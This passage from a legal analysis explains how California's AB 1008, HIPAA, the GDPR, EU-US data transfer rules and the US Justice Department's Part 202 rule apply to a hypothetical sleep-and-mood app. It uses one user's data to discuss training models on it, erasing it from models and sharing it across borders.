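The amendment rules out the defence that a model contains only numbers, but it does not make every model personal information, and it leaves open how a company should determine what a model contains. Read literally, "capable of outputting" could cover the risk model because it produces a score about Marta whenever someone enters her bedtimes. A narrower reading seems more sensible, because the score comes from the data just entered and does not show that the model retained anything from her records in the training data. The fine-tuned language model would be covered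 under either reading if it could reproduce her journal.

If a model contains Marta's personal information, her rights to see, correct and delete it could apply to the model. But AB 1008 does not specify how a company should delete information from a model. California's right to delete also covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. Marta's bedtimes clearly qualify, but the company could argue that a depression score it calculated does not. These rights apply only if California's law covers the company, which may be too small.

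### Is a model trained on PHI also PHI?

HIPAA has no provision like AB 1008. The general definition of PHI applies, so a model contains PHI only if it contains health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to identify one. HHS's proposed update to the Security Rule would confirm that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in prediction models, but it does not specify how to determine whether a model contains PHI.

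A small model that predicts health risks probably contains no protected health information (PHI) if nobody can recover a patient's data from it, unlike a language model that can repeat parts of a patient's journal. Membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's records were in the training data, is harder to classify. HIPAA covers information about the care someone received, so the fact that a person was a patient at a particular clinic could be PHI even if the attacker learned nothing else.

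Whether the model is PHI matters when the clinic's contract with the developer ends. If it is, the developer must return or destroy it where feasible, and generally cannot install it at a sixth clinic. If it is not, HIPAA does not require the developer to give it up, although the contract might.

HIPAA's two de-identification methods were designed for data and are hard to apply to a trained model. Safe Harbor requires a company to remove 18 kinds of identifier, but a model doesn't store them in separate fields that can be deleted. Expert Determination is more flexible, because an expert could assess whether another clinic using the model might extract information about a patient. The expert would need to distinguish a clinic that can only submit queries from one that receives the model's weights. HHS has not said which extraction attacks the expert should test, or how low their success rate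 must be. De-identifying the records before training avoids much of this uncertainty.

HIPAA also gives patients less control than the GDPR does, because it includes no general right to have their records erased. A patient who signed an authorisation for training can revoke it in writing, but this does not undo what the clinic has already done in reliance on the authorisation. The clinic could therefore argue that it need not withdraw a model trained before the revocation.

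### Erasing Marta from a trained model

Suppose Marta lives in Spain, withdraws her consent in June and asks the company to erase her data. Her withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful if she had validly consented to it. The company must still erase her rows and the training files that contain them, unless an exception applies. Whether it must also change the risk model depends on whether the model contains her personal data. If the company can show that the model is anonymous, it has no personal data to erase from it.

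If the company cannot show that, it has three main options:

| Method | What the company can prove | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without her records | That the new model did not learn from them, if its logs are complete | Whether old copies of the model still exist |
| Machine unlearning | That particular attacks no longer recover her data | Whether another attack would |
| Output filters | That the app blocks the outputs it tested | What the model still contains |

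#### Retraining

The company already retrains the risk model every month, so it could leave Marta's data out of the July version. It must train that version from fresh weights, because if it continues training June's, some of her data's influence can carry over even though her rows are gone. It must then delete the June model, including any copies on engineers' laptops or at the Lyon clinic.

The company could reduce the work by dividing its users into 50 groups, training a separate small model on each group and averaging the models' scores. When Marta leaves, it would need to retrain only her group's model. This works for a sleep model but costs far more for a large language model. The app company also cannot retrain a model that belongs to its vendor.

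#### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. The most convincing check is to compare the adjusted model with one retrained without those records, but a company that has the retrained model no longer needs unlearning. A company without a retrained model usually has to test the adjusted one with attacks, and the EDPB warns that such tests cover only the attacks tried.

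Removing a person's record may not remove everything the model has learned about them. One respondent to the German consultation argued that deleting every official picture of Mickey Mouse would not stop a model from learning what he looks like, because copies and references would remain. Likewise, a model could still learn about Marta if her sister's journal mentions her. Pesch considers unlearning costly but usually possible, and warns that removing some people's data can make it easier to extract other people's data from the model. A company should therefore also test whether the altered model reveals data about users who did not ask for erasure.

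#### Output filters

A filter checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Bortnikov and Gosten classify 76% of the responses about people's rights as favouring measures like this, which apply to the system around the model. Only 4% considered machine unlearning usable. Some respondents said filters treat the symptoms, and filters do leave the model's weights unchanged. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting data.

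Hamburg's authority accepted a filter in its review of LLMoin, an AI text system for the city's public administration. LLMoin uses a list of blocked terms to carry out correction and erasure requests. The authority found the system's protections sufficient partly because only a limited group of staff can use it. That reasoning would be less persuasive for a chatbot open to 50,000 app users. A blocklist also has to keep some form of Marta's name to block it, so the company would be storing personal data about her to carry out her erasure request.

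The company could block Marta's name in the fine-tuned chatbot while it prepares a new version without her journal. To find out what to block, it could use a safeguard the EDPB suggests and let users report private text the chatbot produces, along with the prompt. A filter would not help with the risk model, which outputs only a number between 0 and 1. For that model, retraining is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to prove.

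## How do the rules apply to one app in both places?

Suppose the company behind the example app is a US corporation that serves its 30,000 US users itself and its 20,000 EU users through a subsidiary in Dublin. An Ohio clinic pays for a separate version for its 800 patients. The same three AI components run in every version, under these rules:

| AI component | US consumer version | US clinic version | EU version |
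|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Section 5 of the FTC Act, the Health Breach Notification Rule and state law. The vendor's use must match what the company told users. Coding changes little, because journals can name people. | HIPAA. The vendor must sign a business associate agreement, but patients need not sign anything. Coding changes nothing until the text meets a HIPAA de-identification standard. | GDPR. The company needs explicit consent, a processor contract and a legal route for sending data to the US. Coding changes nothing, because the company can identify the user. |
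| In-house risk model | Section 5 and state law. Washington requires consent for a score the user did not ask for. Coding alone changes nothing, but the company can train more freely on data that meets the FTC's and the states' tests. | HIPAA. The clinic's contract is enough for scoring. Training a product for other customers requires patients' authorisation. Coding alone changes nothing, but HIPAA de-identification frees the training data if the contract allows it. | GDPR. The company needs explicit consent for the score and separate consent for training. Coding is a safeguard, but the data stays personal for the company. |
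| Analytics kit | Section 5, the Health Breach Notification Rule and state law. Advertising requires users' authorisation. Coding changes nothing if the kit sends a device identifier. | HIPAA. The supplier needs a business associate agreement to work for the clinic, and patients' authorisation to use the data for advertising. Coding changes nothing if the kit sends a device identifier. | GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. The company needs consent to read the phone and explicit consent to use health data. Coding changes nothing, because the supplier can single out the phone. |

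Replacing names with codes does not by itself exempt the records from the rules in any of the nine cells, because either the company keeps the lookup table or the recipient can recognise a person from the text or a phone from its identifier. Coding makes more difference when the records go to an outsider such as the Lisbon university, which has no lookup table and does not deal with the users.

The company cannot use the same consent screen everywhere. A checkbox labelled "Use my sleep records to train the risk model" could be valid explicit consent in Spain, and it is more than federal law normally requires for a consumer in Ohio. It would not be enough for a patient of the Ohio clinic, because a HIPAA authorisation needs a signature, an expiry date or event, and several required statements.

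### Sending EU data to the United States

The GDPR restricts sending any amount of personal data to organisations outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the Dublin subsidiary sends even one of Marta's journal entries to a language-model vendor in California, it needs a legal route for the transfer as well as a legal ground for using the entry. It also needs a legal route for the records it sends to its US parent.

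Companies mostly transfer personal data out of the EU in one of two ways. The first is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country, or a sector within it, offers "essentially equivalent" protection (Bird & Bird, *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*). The second is under standard contractual clauses, which are terms published by the Commission in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

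The current adequacy decision for the US, adopted on July 10, 2023, covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. They join by publicly committing to its privacy principles, which the FTC can enforce. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Dublin subsidiary can use the framework only if the vendor has joined.

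#### The Latombe case

The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor (unrelated to HIPAA's Safe Harbor) in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards (WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025)). The US responded with an executive order in October 2022 that tightened the privacy safeguards that intelligence agencies must follow. The US also created the Data Protection Review Court to handle complaints from people in the EU (eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*).

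Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court depends on the US executive, and that US agencies collect data in transit from the EU in bulk without prior approval from a court or independent authority. The General Court dismissed the case on September 3, 2025. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the General Court found that there were adequate safeguards for the review court's independence and that judicial review after bulk collection was sufficient.

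The General Court's ruling covers only the position in July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision. Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data* quotes the court's finding that the US ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption of the contested decision". The Commission must keep monitoring US law and can suspend or amend its decision if that law changes. Euronews (2025) reported that the next evaluation is due in 2027.

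Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025 (Case C-703/25 P). *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. Two concern the review court, including whether it is a tribunal "previously established by law". The other two concern the lack of prior approval for bulk collection and the President's power to secretly update the permitted objectives of that collection. The Court had not ruled by November 19, 2026, and companies can keep using the framework in the meantime.

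#### A new dispute about the FTC

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The ruling matters because the 2023 adequacy decision refers explicitly to the FTC's independence. In July 2026 the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework. noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transfers. Max Schrems, whose cases ended both earlier arrangements, said in August that his team was drafting a new challenge.

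Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, replied that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. He added that a complaint goes first to the company and can then go to an independent dispute body and to arbitration before it reaches the FTC. His answer is fair for everyday complaints but less convincing on the legal question of whether commissioners whom the President can dismiss would act against a company he favours.

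Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told the same conference that the ruling does not affect other ways of transferring data, such as standard contractual clauses. That is plausible for a dispute about the FTC, because the clauses rely on the contract and on institutions other than the FTC to enforce it. The clauses would help less if the Court ruled against US surveillance law. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld them but required senders to check whether the law of the recipient's country would prevent the recipient from complying with them. If Latombe won on bulk collection, the Dublin subsidiary would have to explain how a vendor in California could protect Marta's journal under the surveillance law that the Court had just found inadequate.

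The company can still sign the clauses now, so that it has another lawful way to transfer the data if the framework ends for another reason. It can also reduce the risk by sending the vendor Marta's average sleep instead of her journal. Renting the vendor's servers in Frankfurt would be of limited help, because the GDPR still treats it as a transfer if the vendor's engineers can open the data from California.

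### Sending US data to six countries

The US has no general equivalent of these transfer rules, but since April 8, 2025, a Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202) has restricted certain foreign countries' access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. The department's *Data Security* calls the restrictions "effectively export controls" and says that foreign adversaries could use such data for espionage, surveillance and developing AI.

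The six countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", a term unrelated to HIPAA's "covered entities". Covered persons include companies based in the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned by such companies, and people who live mainly in one of the six countries. An Irish analytics firm half owned by a Shanghai company is therefore a covered person.

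#### Counting the 30,000 users

For health data, the threshold is more than 10,000 US persons within 12 months. The example app's 30,000 US users exceed it, while the clinic's 800 patients are far below it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* applies the threshold to the combined data that one US company gives one recipient. If the company gave a Shanghai firm records on 4,000 users in January, 4,000 others in April and 3,000 more in September, the total of 11,000 would exceed the threshold.

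US persons include everyone in the US and US citizens abroad. If Marta lives in Spain and has a US passport, she counts towards the 10,000, and the GDPR protects the same record.

Some data has a much lower threshold, which is 1,000 devices for location data accurate to within 1,000 metres and 1,000 people for typing patterns enrolled in a system that recognises people. If the analytics kit reported both moods and precise locations, the lower threshold for locations would apply to the combined file.

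#### De-identified data still counts

The rule defines health data by its content, regardless of who holds it. The definition includes symptoms, psychological history and exercise logs, and the Justice Department's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025), gives fitness apps as an example. Data counts even if the company has anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted it. A file on the 30,000 users could therefore meet every Safe Harbor requirement and still fall under Part 202. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) gives health care organisations a similar warning.

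The Justice Department reasons that hostile governments can still use anonymised data to identify people. Its approach is much stricter than that of HHS or the EDPB, but it makes sense for these recipients because an intelligence service may have stolen travel or insurance records to compare with the file. An expert would not normally expect a university to have such records.

Depression scores are harder to classify, but the company should treat them as health data. The rule's definition of health data covers information that indicates someone's present or future mental health, which fits a score of 0.71 well. When asked about inferences from financial data, the department answered that sensitive data does not include "inferences on their own". But it also states that the regulation prevails over its answers if they conflict.

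#### Which deals the rule allows

Once the data exceeds the threshold, the result depends on the recipient and the type of deal:

| Who would receive the 30,000 users' records | Result |
|---|---|
| A Shanghai advertising firm, through the analytics kit | Prohibited |
| A cloud host in Hong Kong | Allowed only with the required security measures |
| An engineer living in Shenzhen whom the company employs | Allowed only with the required security measures |
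| The Lisbon university, which pays for a licence | Allowed if the contract bans resale to the six countries or covered persons, and the company reports violations |
| A language-model vendor in California | Generally outside the rule |

The security measures come from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and include masking and encrypting data. Coding the data can therefore help the company use the Hong Kong host, although the rule still covers coded data.

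Marta's consent would make no difference. The Justice Department left out an exception for people who agree to the transfer because it sees a threat to national security even then. Under the GDPR, by contrast, explicit consent is often a company's best option for handling health data.

Duties to investigate and audit restricted deals have applied since October 6, 2025. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on July 15, 2026, and its definitions included Venezuela.

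### Combining a Safe Harbor file with EU records

Suppose the company wants one training file for its risk model. It has a Safe Harbor file on the 800 Ohio patients, made with the clinic's permission, and it removes the same 18 kinds of identifier from its EU users' records. Both sets of records now contain only random codes, the year, hours of sleep, daily steps and moods.

Although the rows look alike, the Ohio rows are outside HIPAA, while the EU rows are still personal data because the company has the original records and can match the rows to them. The company needs the EU users' explicit consent to train on their rows. If 12,000 of the 20,000 EU users agree, the combined file can have 12,800 rows.

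Combining the files does not by itself bring the Ohio rows back under HIPAA. But if someone used both the clinic version and an EU account during the same month, the same step counts would appear in both sets of rows. The company could then use the EU account to identify the person in the clinic record. Such overlaps should be rare, and the company should not search for them.

The GDPR could also apply to the Ohio patients' data, because it covers organisations established in the EU wherever the people in their records live. If engineers in Dublin train the model, they must assess whether anyone could reasonably identify the Ohio patients, and de-identifying the data under Safe Harbor does not settle that question. A month of daily step counts is probably unique to each patient, and the US parent still has the original records. If the parent trains the model in the US instead, the Dublin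 subsidiary needs a lawful way to transfer the EU rows there, but the Ohio rows are more likely to stay under US law alone.

The company should therefore store the two files separately and combine them only for the training run. It must be able to find an EU user's row if she withdraws her consent, so it needs a protected link between her code and her account. The people who train the model should have no such link for the Ohio patients. If the company labels the rows by origin, "US" and "EU" are enough, since naming the clinic would reveal that a row belongs to one of only 800 patients.

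### A vendor that wants to keep the logs

Now suppose the language-model vendor offers the company a 20% discount in exchange for permission to keep users' questions and journal entries for a year and train its general model on them.

For EU users, the vendor can keep short-term logs as a processor if the company instructs it to, for example to investigate faults. If the vendor trained its general model on Marta's data, it would become a controller, so in practice both the vendor and the company would need her explicit consent, separate from her consent to use the chatbot. If only 6,000 of the 20,000 EU users agreed, the app would have to mark their requests so that the vendor did not keep everyone else's for training.

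Even Marta's consent would not cover health data about other people. Her journal might say that her sister has stopped taking antidepressants, and Marta cannot give explicit consent for her sister. The company would have to either remove such passages reliably or, much more easily, exclude journals from the offer.

The vendor is a business associate for the Ohio clinic's patients, and training its general model would not normally count as work for the clinic. The vendor would therefore need the patients' authorisation, and the discount could make the deal a sale of PHI. It could avoid both problems by de-identifying the logs first, if every contract in the chain up to the clinic allows it.

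For US consumers, the answer depends more on the company's promises. If it told users that vendors would process their questions only to answer them, accepting the offer could be deceptive under section 5. It could also be an unauthorised disclosure under the Health Breach Notification Rule. In Washington, the discount might make the deal a sale, which each user would have to authorise.

The company could tell the vendor that users rated 14% of answers about insomnia as unhelpful, and write artificial conversations that reproduce the problem. This would be less risky than sharing real journals, and the vendor would still learn what to fix.

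### Moving the model onto the phone

Finally, suppose the company moves both the risk model and a small chatbot onto users' phones. If they work without sending anything out, many duties fall away:

| Duty | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| A processor contract or business associate agreement with the language-model vendor | Falls away, because the vendor receives no data |
| A legal route for sending EU users' questions to the US | Falls away |
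| Notifying users if someone breaks into a central database | Falls away for new data that stays on the phone |
| Protecting and deleting records the company collected earlier | Stays until the company has deleted them |
| Telling users the truth about what the app does | Stays |
| Obtaining EU users' explicit consent to the depression score | Probably stays if the company counts as a controller |

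The last row is uncertain because the company would never see the score. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), the Court of Justice held that an organisation can share a controller's responsibility without having access to the data. The app company chooses what the model estimates, which records it uses and how often it runs, so it looks more like a controller than a spreadsheet maker does, since spreadsheet users decide what to calculate. The company would have a stronger case that it is not a controller if the model ran only when a user asked for a score. Asking for consent in the phone app takes little effort and would let the company avoid this dispute.

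In the clinic version, the phone would presumably still send Marta's score to her doctor. HIPAA would still apply to the clinic. If the score went directly to the clinic's system and the developer couldn't access it, the developer would probably not be a business associate for that data. If the developer's support staff could open patients' records to fix problems, the developer would be a business associate again.

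The company would also have to check everything else the app sends. Suppose it advertises that "your data never leaves your phone", but the analytics kit still reports "low mood logged", or a crash report includes part of a journal entry. The promise would be false, and the FTC could treat it as deceptive. The duties that had stopped applying would also apply again to any data that the company or its suppliers received.

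Moving the model onto 50,000 phones would make it harder for the company to show that the model is anonymous under the GDPR, because anyone with the app could try to copy the weights and spend as long as they like trying to extract personal data from them.

The problem is most serious for a chatbot fine-tuned on users' journals, and it could also matter under Part 202. One of that rule's examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the US health data it was trained on. A US company that knowingly licenses such a chatbot to covered persons breaks the rule if it should have known that they could extract the data, even if nobody bought the chatbot for that purpose. Offering the fine-tuned chatbot to app users in Hong Kong could raise the same problem. The company could avoid it by using a chatbot that runs on the phone, was never trained on the journals, and reads Marta's entries only when she asks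 a question.
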